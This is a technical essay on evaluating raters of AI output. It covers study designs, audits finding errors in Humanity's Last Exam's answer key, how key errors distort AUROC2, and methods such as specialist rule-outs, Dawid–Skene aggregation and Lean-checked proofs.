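| Design | Different wrong answers | Ratings of them | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment: 106 raters share 12 | 12 | 1,272 | 7.3 |
| The same with 1,000 raters | 12 | 12,000 | 7.2 |
| Preliminary experiment: 192 raters see one each | 48 | 192 | 4.8 |
| 106 raters see 12 each from a pool of 120 | 120 | 1,272 | 2.6 |

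Treating the 1,272 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, about five times too small. The preliminary experiment used 192 questions, 48 of which the model had got wrong, so it would give a better estimate with less than a sixth of the ratings. But four questions per person were too few to score anyone individually. The last design gives each rater enough questions for at least a rough individual score and covers many more errors. Raters' pay would be no higher, but experts would have to prepare ten times as many questions.

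Radiologists face the same issue when several doctors read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains that an analysis which treats the readers as a random sample but the cases as fixed applies only to those cases. To draw conclusions about other cases, the analysis has to treat both as samples. Adding raters can't solve the problem in studies of misinformation either. The first experiment by Aslett and colleagues collected 2,275 ratings of only 13 false articles.

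Sharing questions among raters also magnifies any mistake in the answer key. If the key were wrong about one of the 12 questions, the auditor would mislabel every rater's verdicts on it, and averaging over raters would not reduce the error.

### One right answer out of two

These questions imitate hard-to-verify work better than a story with a time limit does, because most raters couldn't have answered them with more reading time alone. They are still much easier to check than an open-ended report. A rater knows that exactly one of two options is correct, so evidence against "B" is evidence for "A", and someone who understands nothing has an even chance of being right. A rater reviewing a business plan or a research summary usually has no second version to compare it with, and the output may be only partly right, or wrong in a way nobody has thought to ask about.

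The two people who scored around 90% with web searches alone also show that a skilled researcher could settle most of these questions from public sources. An auditor shouldn't assume that raters' confidence would be similar on work where no such sources exist. Raters might become more cautious, or they might find even less that contradicts the model and trust it more.

GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably get many of these questions right. An auditor would then need harder questions to find enough natural mistakes, and fewer experts could confirm the answers to those questions.

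### Calculating AUROC2 from the ratings

Recchia and colleagues published their code and data but did not report AUROC2. To calculate it, an analyst would need each rater's second and third ratings on every question, along with GPT-4's answer and the correct one. The first rating can't measure confidence in a verdict on GPT-4's answer because the rater gave it before seeing that answer. The analyst would then convert the later ratings into verdicts and confidence, as with the single scale that Wen and colleagues used.

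The researchers counted ratings of exactly 50% as half correct when they calculated accuracy, but AUROC2 requires every verdict to be right or wrong. The simplest solution is to leave these ratings out and report how many there were. The analyst should also use the original slider values, because the researchers changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% for their log-odds calculations, which would turn some differences in confidence into ties.

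Acceptances and rejections of GPT-4's answers are best scored separately. Among acceptances, AUROC2 measures whether raters were more confident in the model's right answers than in its wrong ones, which is what a company would most want to know. Comparing this score before and after research would show whether the research helped. Some raters may have rejected too few answers for their rejections to be scored separately.

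Individual scores would be imprecise in any case. Rahnev also tested the precision of the 17 measures by corrupting 2% of people's confidence ratings. With 400 trials, the measures fell by an average of 1.04 standard deviations of their normal fluctuation, but with 50 trials they fell by only 0.35. An analyst with 48 questions per rater could easily miss a real difference between two people. Rahnev warns that mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores. Pooling surgery with Lojban could inflate a rater's AUROC2, just as pooling the students in the DeepFact study could have inflated theirs. Scoring each subject separately would avoid this but leave only 12 questions per score.

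An average over all raters would be more useful. To estimate its uncertainty, the analyst could repeatedly resample both raters and questions and recalculate the average each time. Resampling only the raters would leave out the uncertainty that comes from having just 12 wrong answers. The analyst should also analyze the two groups separately and repeat the analysis without anyone who shared the work, since at least one participant delegated the task to someone else.

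## Expert answer keys and their errors: Humanity's Last Exam

A handful of experts can confirm the answers to a 48-question test, but a test with thousands of questions in a hundred fields needs many specialists, whose work few other people can check. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it. Four outside groups have since checked some or all of its answer key.

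A model taking the exam gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, so the model serves as the rater and its answer as the verdict. An auditor could also use the exam's answer key to test people who judge the models' answers.

### Questions chosen because models disagreed with the key

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each question came with a short answer and a detailed solution. The best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

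Several leading models of 2024 tried to answer each question before any reviewer saw it. A short-answer question went to reviewers only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. About 13,000 questions had passed after more than 70,000 logged attempts.

A model "fails" when its answer differs from the contributor's, so the filter selects questions where the contributor was wrong as well as hard questions. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, and the models failed all of these, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%. The real numbers are unknown, partly because contributors could try several versions of a question, but any filter of this kind raises the share of wrong reference answers.

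Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. The organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers made the final selection. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In that time, a biologist could judge whether the hummingbird question was clear and precise, but probably couldn't confirm the number of tendons. Phan and colleagues recognised this weakness. After the release they invited the public to report errors, and they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

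### How many of the answers are wrong

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published the first outside audit in July 2025. The audit used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. As The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

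Phan and colleagues responded by having several experts review each question in a set covering biology, chemistry and health, and letting the question's author reply to objections. Experts still disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question to which even one expert objected would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that was needed to confirm the answer. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on a sample of 200 questions.

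Both ways of counting errors can mislead. If three experts each wrongly object to 5% of sound answers, and do so independently, at least one will object to 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of sound answers. But authors know their questions far better than the reviewers do and have a reason to defend them, so some wrong answers may still be accepted after the authors reply. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't look up.

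### HLE-Verified

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question's problem, final answer and rationale (the worked solution) separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at the question, and software compared their answers with the reference answer. Finally, the project's own experts weighed the evidence and passed a question only if they found no fault in the problem or the answer. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

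For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and models suggested more. The project's experts chose or combined these proposals, with instructions to change as little as possible and keep testing the same knowledge. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled uncertain, because settling them would take unusual assumptions, outside authorities or specialist knowledge that the project lacked.

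Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected the rationale or the wording of the problem, so they do not mean that 46% of the exam's answers were wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, reviewers judged 58.6% of the final answers valid and 38.2% invalid. The results also give a rough estimate of how many changes affected scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and by 10.0 on the whole text-only exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 10.0 ÷ 38.0 = 26% of the total. Most other models' figures give almost the same share.

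Some corrections fix clear errors. The original answer to one medical question placed the damage that had paralysed an eye in the wrong part of the brainstem. Other corrections depend on how the question is read. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because hardware calculates the two passes differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the old answer.

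### Models as advisers on the key

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba and its Qwen team, which builds language models, and they tested two Qwen models along with others. There is no obvious sign of favouritism in the results. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full text-only exam, while the six other models in the main comparison gained between 7.8 and 11.5. But all these models could have benefited if the revised key moved towards answers that language models tend to give.

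The researchers use model answers as diagnostic evidence but leave the final decision to experts, and they do not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer is correct. Still, as in the audit-then-score procedure, an answer in the key is more likely to get another review if the models reject it than if it is wrong and the models make the same mistake. Here, outside experts did at least screen every question.

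*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that many contributors to a new benchmark revised their questions, and sometimes their reference answers, after seeing models' responses. Some of these changes were probably improvements, but an answer key revised this way is no longer independent of those models.

One safeguard is for experts to think about a question before they see anyone else's answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers of two other physics benchmarks to outline their own solution before reading the official one. For one of these benchmarks, the official solutions were not public, so the reviewers had to derive all the answers themselves.

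### When most of the "mistakes" belong to the key

For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues examined only answers that the automatic grader had rejected. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics PhD students traced 86 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, four to the grader, and eight to the model.

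One question, about the angles two observers see between four stars, asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair of stars to 1 − cos θ for another. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, and the reference answer was −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative, so a reviewer could have rejected the reference answer without solving the problem. The written solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic mistake at the end.

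Most of the 86 decisions were probably harder than this. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 failures and agreed on the cause of 60. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled every disagreement. The reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) also checked physics questions from the exam in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a wrong or physically meaningless reference answer.

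| Audit | Questions checked | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 200, all subjects | Expert disagreement after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer incorrect or misleading according to the literature | About 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any fault that needed revision | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
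| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | Reference answer wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 physics questions, out of 202, that a model always failed | Faulty question or reference answer | 86, or 43% of the 202 |

The audits covered different questions and defined faults differently, so averaging their percentages would be meaningless. But they support a working assumption that at least one in ten reference answers is wrong or disputable, even though experts wrote and reviewed the exam. The share may be far higher for physics.

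### Right answers that look overconfident

A model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On questions whose problem or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. That puts its average confidence at about 77% (14 + 63) before the revision and 80% (52 + 28) after it. Its confidence hardly changed, so more than half of its apparent overconfidence on these questions disappeared because the questions and answers changed. Part of the improvement could be circular, since models helped with the revisions.

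Errors in the answer key can't explain all the overconfidence researchers have found with this exam. When Phan and colleagues released it, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points. Even if 15.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-4o had been right on all of those questions, its accuracy would have been about 18%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would still have exceeded 70 points.

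Zhai and colleagues also suggest using low confidence to find faulty questions. When the problem statement was faulty, models' average confidence was 1.8 to 11.1 points lower before the repair than after it. This makes sense when a problem is ambiguous or lacks information, because a model can detect the fault. But a model taking the exam isn't given the reference answer, so an error in that answer doesn't affect its confidence.

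Confident disagreement with the key is a more promising sign of a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions by an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. All twelve tested models had failed 94 of the questions, with at least eight choosing the same alternative answer each time. The audit recorded a fault in 59 of these questions. In the other 35, either the models shared a mistake or the auditing model missed a fault, so agreement among models is a reason to check an answer but not enough to change it.

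### How random errors in the key lower AUROC2

A faulty key's effect on AUROC2 is less obvious than its effect on calibration, but an auditor can calculate it exactly if the label errors are unrelated to confidence.

Let α be the share of verdicts labeled right that are really wrong, and β the share of verdicts labeled wrong that are really right. Let A be the true AUROC2. An auditor who uses the faulty key picks one verdict labeled right and one labeled wrong, and checks whether the first has the higher confidence. There are four possible pairs:

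| "Right" verdict is really | "Wrong" verdict is really | Chance of this pair | Chance that the "right" verdict has more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| Right | Right | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| Wrong | Right | αβ | 1 − A |

The last column counts ties as half. It requires that, among verdicts that are really right, those with a wrong label have the same spread of confidence as the others, and likewise among verdicts that are really wrong. Two really right verdicts are then equally likely to come out on top, and in the last row the labels are reversed. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives:

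observed AUROC2 = (1 − α)(1 − β)A + ½(1 − α)β + ½α(1 − β) + αβ(1 − A)

Subtracting ½ from both sides and collecting terms simplifies this to:

observed AUROC2 − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC2 − 0.5)

Machine learning researchers already use this result in a slightly different form. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states an equivalent formula and credits it to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019).

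Suppose a rater judges 100 AI answers as "correct" or "flawed". Eighty of the verdicts are right, and the key is wrong on 10% of the items, spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, each error in the key reverses a label. Eight right verdicts become "wrong" and two wrong verdicts become "right":

- Labeled right: 72 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones, so α = 2/74 = 0.03.
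- Labeled wrong: 18 wrong verdicts and 8 right ones, so β = 8/26 = 0.31.

The multiplier is 1 − 2/74 − 8/26 = 0.67. If the true AUROC2 is 0.80, the observed value is 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.70. The key is wrong on only a tenth of the items, but the score loses a third of its distance from chance. Most of that loss comes from β (8/26). Because most verdicts are right, most of the key's errors label right verdicts as wrong, and these make up almost a third of the small group labeled wrong.

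More accurate raters therefore lose more. The next table shows the observed AUROC2 for raters whose true value is always 0.80.

| Rater's true accuracy | Key wrong on 5% of items | Key wrong on 10% | Key wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

An auditor could conclude that the most accurate rater is the worst at recognizing their own mistakes, even though all three raters are equally good at it. GPT-5.6-Sol's physics results are an extreme case. Of its 98 answers marked wrong, only eight were clearly its own mistakes. If the other 90 were all defensible, and every answer the grader accepted was right, the multiplier would be 8/98 = 0.08, and a true AUROC2 of 0.80 would appear as 0.52. This is only an illustration, because many of the faulty questions have no single right answer. But as models improve, the errors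 in an old answer key can come to outnumber the models' own.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p: observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. An auditor needs to be careful when applying it to raters. It matches the formula above when right and wrong verdicts are equally common, but for the rater with 80 right verdicts it gives 0.74 instead of 0.70, which is too optimistic.

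Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors unrelated to confidence do not systematically favour any method of measuring a model's uncertainty. This is true when the methods all score the same answers, because α and β are then the same for each method. But different raters give different verdicts, so α and β vary between raters, and comparisons between raters can be unfair even when the errors in the key are completely random.

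An auditor who knows α and β can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed distance from 0.5 by the multiplier. To estimate α and β, experts would have to recheck random samples of both the verdicts labeled right and those labeled wrong. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers, so their audit provides evidence only about β. The correction also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.5 when the multiplier is 0.67 and by more than 3 when the rater is 95% accurate and the key is wrong on 10% of items. For very accurate raters, improving the key is much more useful than correcting for its errors.

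### Mistakes that experts and raters share

Errors in the key are often related to raters' confidence. A doctor and the specialist who wrote the key may both have trained under a guideline that is now outdated. If an AI output follows that guideline, the doctor confidently calls it correct, and the key also marks it correct. The auditor then records the doctor's confident mistake as a confident, correct verdict.

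The effect depends on which verdicts the key's errors fall on. Suppose a rater gives 80 right verdicts, 56 of them with high confidence, and 20 wrong ones, 8 of them with high confidence. The two-level formula gives a true AUROC2 of 0.65. The table shows the effect of a key that is wrong on six of the 100 items.

| Where the six errors fall | Verdicts labeled right | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in the key | 80 | 0.65 |
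| Confident right verdicts, where the rater knew better than the experts | 74 | 0.57 |
| Random verdicts (average result) | 76 | 0.62 |
| Confident wrong verdicts, where rater and experts shared a mistake | 86 | 0.79 |

Shared mistakes make the rater look both more accurate and more self-aware. They can't be detected from the data, because a shared mistake looks the same as a right verdict. An auditor who knew only that 6% of the key was wrong and applied the formula for random errors would move the score further from its true value, from 0.79 to 0.98.

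Santilli and colleagues found this kind of distortion in automatic tests of language models. They scored eight methods of estimating a model's uncertainty against several automatic checks of whether an answer was correct. Some uncertainty methods gave longer answers lower confidence, and some of the correctness checks, which compared an answer's wording with a reference, also penalised long answers. With those checks, answer length alone performed competitively as a measure of uncertainty. Length came last when a language model judged correctness instead, a method that agreed better with human annotators. Human raters and experts could also share biases, such as a preference for fluent explanations or familiar sources.

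An auditor can also produce a flattering result by choosing a favorable answer key. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures of uncertainty on question-answering datasets. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words, ranked in the top three on 12.5% of the datasets when the researchers averaged over several AI judges, but on 44.4% when they picked the correctness check that favored it most. An auditor should therefore choose the answer key before looking at raters' scores.

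The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam discarded questions on which the models of 2024 matched the answer key, so the original key probably contained few mistakes that those models also made. This filter did not address mistakes that human raters share with the contributors. Later models may also share different mistakes with the key. Ansari and colleagues would have missed any such mistakes in the 104 physics questions on which the grader accepted one of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers, because they did not review those questions.

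Other audits have deliberately included questions that every tested model answered correctly, according to the answer key. *From Small to Large* mixed 60 random questions of this kind, which all twelve of its models had answered correctly, with 552 that at least some had missed, and did not tell the auditing model which were which. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had other research groups in its consortium recheck 20 questions that all 21 tested models had answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest models had. Experts removed two of the benchmark's 380 multiple-choice questions from scoring and set aside another 19 for revision.

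Rechecking agreed items reveals shared mistakes only if the new checker doesn't share them. An AI auditor may have learned the same false claim as the models it checks, and an expert with the same training as the rater may make the same mistake. A laboratory measurement, a calculation by a different method or an expert from another school of thought is more likely to expose the mistake than another opinion from the same group.

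## Labels without a full expert verdict: partial answers, pooled raters and later proof

Zhai and colleagues' experts could not settle 689 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For items like these, an auditor may still be able to get a partial answer from a specialist, infer an answer from several imperfect raters, or wait for later evidence.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

A heart specialist can be certain that an illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses judgments like this to estimate how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions. Each of the K options belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the auditor picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that field. If the specialist says yes, the correct answer is known; otherwise,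 one option is ruled out.

If the AI system's answer is right, it is never the option that a "no" rules out. If it is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, any of which the specialist was equally likely to rule out, so it escapes with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Solving for the system's accuracy gives:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of "no" questions on which the AI's answer was not the one ruled out.

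Suppose a rater has accepted an AI system's answers to 400 four-option questions, and 280 of the answers are correct. The specialists say "yes" to about 100 questions and "no" to about 300. They rule out the AI's answer in about 30 of those 300 and leave it standing in the other 270, so q is 270/300 = 0.9. The estimated accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which matches the true accuracy of 280/400.

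Yet the 300 "no" replies label only 30 of the rater's verdicts, all as wrong. The other 270 acceptances get no label, because an answer that one objection doesn't rule out can still be wrong, as 60 of these are. A "no" can prove a rejection right if the rater rejected the very answer that the specialist ruled out, but it can prove an acceptance right only if there were just two options. Otherwise, every verdict that a "no" can label concerns a flawed output, so these labels favour raters who are surer when they reject, as the mostly false hidden claims in the DeepFact study did. In this example, AUROC2 can't be computed, because none of the labelled verdicts is right.

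An auditor can still estimate AUROC2 for the whole group by applying the formula separately at each confidence level. The paper does not do this, but choosing the specialists at random makes the method valid.

| Rater's confidence | Acceptances with a "no" | AI's answer ruled out | q | Estimated right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 85%, or 170 |
| Low | 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 40%, or 40 |

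An estimated 170 of the 210 right verdicts and 30 of the 90 wrong ones have high confidence, so the two-level formula gives an AUROC2 of 0.74.

The estimate is imprecise. The 40% in the second row has a standard error of 12 percentage points, compared with 5 if the auditor had 100 full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, an auditor needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) "no" replies, where A is the system's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, the auditor needs 3.9 times as many replies as full answers, but with 16 options and 20% accuracy, the auditor needs 71 times as many. When the researchers had a model sort Japanese company reports into 16 industries, its accuracy estimated from the ruled-out options alone was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

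The researchers generated all these replies from existing answer keys, so the replies contain none of the hesitation or mistakes that real specialists would show. With four options, the formula triples any error in q.

An auditor checking only one AI system may do better to ask the specialist whose field contains the AI's answer, because a yes or a no then settles whether the output is correct. But specialists who know how the auditor chose them may defer to the AI, and some can rule out an illness much more easily than confirm one. Neither method can label work that has no fixed list of possible answers. The paper suggests that auditors could divide up some of this work, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part.

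### Error rates from agreement alone

If several raters have judged the same items, their pattern of agreement contains information about who is reliable. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard way of using it in 1979. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater calls flawed outputs flawed and how often the rater calls correct outputs flawed. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) describes the fitting as a loop that alternately improves these matrices and the inferred answers. A typical version works like this:

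1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's confusion matrix. Also estimate how common flawed outputs are.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed, which gives reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The result is a maximum-likelihood fit, which is the combination of confusion matrices and class frequencies that makes the observed verdicts most probable (*AGORA*, 2026).

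It may seem odd that error rates can come out of a calculation that contains no correct answers. A simplified case shows how. Suppose each rater is as accurate on flawed outputs as on correct ones, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters with accuracies p and r agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

which rearranges to 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2r − 1).

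Three raters give three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cai on 66%, and Ben and Cai on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ann, 2p − 1 is √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cai.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the analyst has to assume the raters are better than chance. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) builds this assumption into its version of the model.

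The assumption that raters err independently is more dangerous. Suppose Ann and Ben trained together, are each right 70% of the time, and agree on 95% of items. Cai is right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 66%. The equations give accuracies of 97% for Ann and Ben and 67% for Cai, because they count Ann and Ben's shared errors as evidence of skill. The inferred answers will match Ann and Ben's wherever the two agree, including the 27.5% of items on which both are wrong. If an auditor used these answers as a key, most of Cai's confident corrections would count as confident mistakes.

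A hard item can mislead every rater, even if they didn't train together. Han and colleagues point out that the original model leaves out item difficulty, and they add it in theirs. Most other extensions also keep some form of the independence assumption, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which models the dependence directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the original model on nine AI judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how much independent information the panel contained with a formula from survey statistics:

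effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene answers were right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a majority vote (72.0%). On another dataset they were slightly better (89.5% against 88.7%). The answer key was itself decided by a vote, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

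Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of a set of comparisons between two answers. But they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information, but the majority vote was no more accurate than that of these three.

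Pooling raters' judgments gives each item a probability instead of a verdict. Items near 50% have no usable label, and when the whole pool makes the same mistake, the label is confident but wrong. An auditor also has to exclude the rater being scored from the pool, because otherwise that rater's own verdicts help decide which answers are right.

### A few expert labels among many cheap ones

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a statistical model that also uses a small amount of trusted data. Maven combines scarce expert labels with plentiful crowdworker labels to estimate how well an AI model performs on yes-or-no tasks. Its estimates are less biased than those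 from crowd labels alone and have less random error than those from expert labels alone. The researchers have used it on production models at Meta.

A much simpler calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose crowdworkers mark 85% of a rater's 1,000 verdicts as right. Both crowdworkers and experts label another 100 verdicts, chosen at random. The crowd marks 84 of these as right and the experts mark 76, and they disagree on 12. The crowd's figure is 8 points too high on this sample, so the auditor subtracts 8 points from 85% and estimates the rater's accuracy at 77%. The standard error is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the experts' 100 labels alone. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 45 more of them. The saving in practice can be similar or larger. An earlier abstract of the Maven paper reports that its method cut labeling costs by 42% on one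 production model for the same precision.

For a confidence score, the auditor would have to make this correction separately for confident and unconfident verdicts, because a convincing mistake may fool both the rater and the crowd. Maven might be adapted for this. It models how an AI model's scores rank the items, and it fills in missing expert labels with estimates. An auditor could replace the AI model's score with the rater's confidence, and "yes" with "right verdict".

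But the method still needs experts who can settle a random sample. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, similarly infer what experts would have said if asked, allowing for correlation between experts' opinions. If the experts can settle only the easier items, an auditor learns how the crowd errs on those but has to guess how it errs on the rest. The estimated labels are therefore least trustworthy for the hardest items, which never get an expert label.

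### Voting or talking it over

When experts disagree, an auditor can count their votes or have them discuss the item. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness, on a scale from none to the most advanced stage. They then discussed the photographs they had graded differently until all three agreed.

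The individual specialists caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88%, and the other 12% were found only through discussion. If three graders with these hit rates missed cases independently, their majority vote would catch 87–89%, so the vote did about as well as could be expected. But the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed about, so a case that all three missed counts as healthy in the consensus.

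Discussion helped partly because voting can't remove some causes of error. Dust on a camera lens, for example, leaves the same spot in photograph after photograph, and the spot looks like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an early sign of the disease. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the set, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. The most common causes were missed bulges (36%) and spots or other artifacts (20%).

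Krause and colleagues also measured a larger improvement with the better key. They were developing software to grade the photographs and tried giving it sharper images. Its ROC AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus as the key, but the gain was only about 1% when they used the majority vote. An auditor comparing two ways of asking raters for their confidence could likewise miss a real improvement by using a weaker key.

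The specialists' consensus rested partly on convention. They found gray areas in the official definitions, such as between moderate and severe disease, and agreed on more precise definitions than doctors normally use. A rater who follows the usual definitions could be marked wrong on a borderline photograph even if they overlooked nothing. The auditor should either give raters the refined definitions before testing them or leave out borderline photographs.

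Discussion can't supply evidence that is missing from the photograph. Diagnosing swelling at the center of the retina generally requires a three-dimensional image or a special scan. The specialists had only flat photographs, so they graded yellowish deposits as a stand-in. The photographs therefore have no label for the swelling itself.

### Confidence now, proof later

For some mathematical work, an auditor can record raters' verdicts and confidence now and score them once a computer has checked the proof in Lean. Until recently, writing the formal proof would have taken far too long. People needed about 20 work-years to write one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million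 lines of Lean in 11 days.

A formal proof can be checked so quickly that an auditor has little time to collect raters' confidence before the result is known. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that a checking program written independently of Lean's own had accepted the proof by 19:05 UTC on the day Alpöge released it. Raters asked for their confidence the next morning might simply have been repeating what they had heard. A famous proof also provides only one item, and scoring a rater takes about a hundred.

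OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 comes closer to a usable set. About 45% came with some Lean code, but Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns against treating such code as proof that a paper is right. Lean checks that a proof proves a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

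The post uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof, and an auditor might wrongly blame the mathematics.

A formal statement that claims too little is more dangerous for an answer key, because its proof will pass. In around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. If an auditor labeled the paper correct because the code passed, no computer would have checked its central claim.

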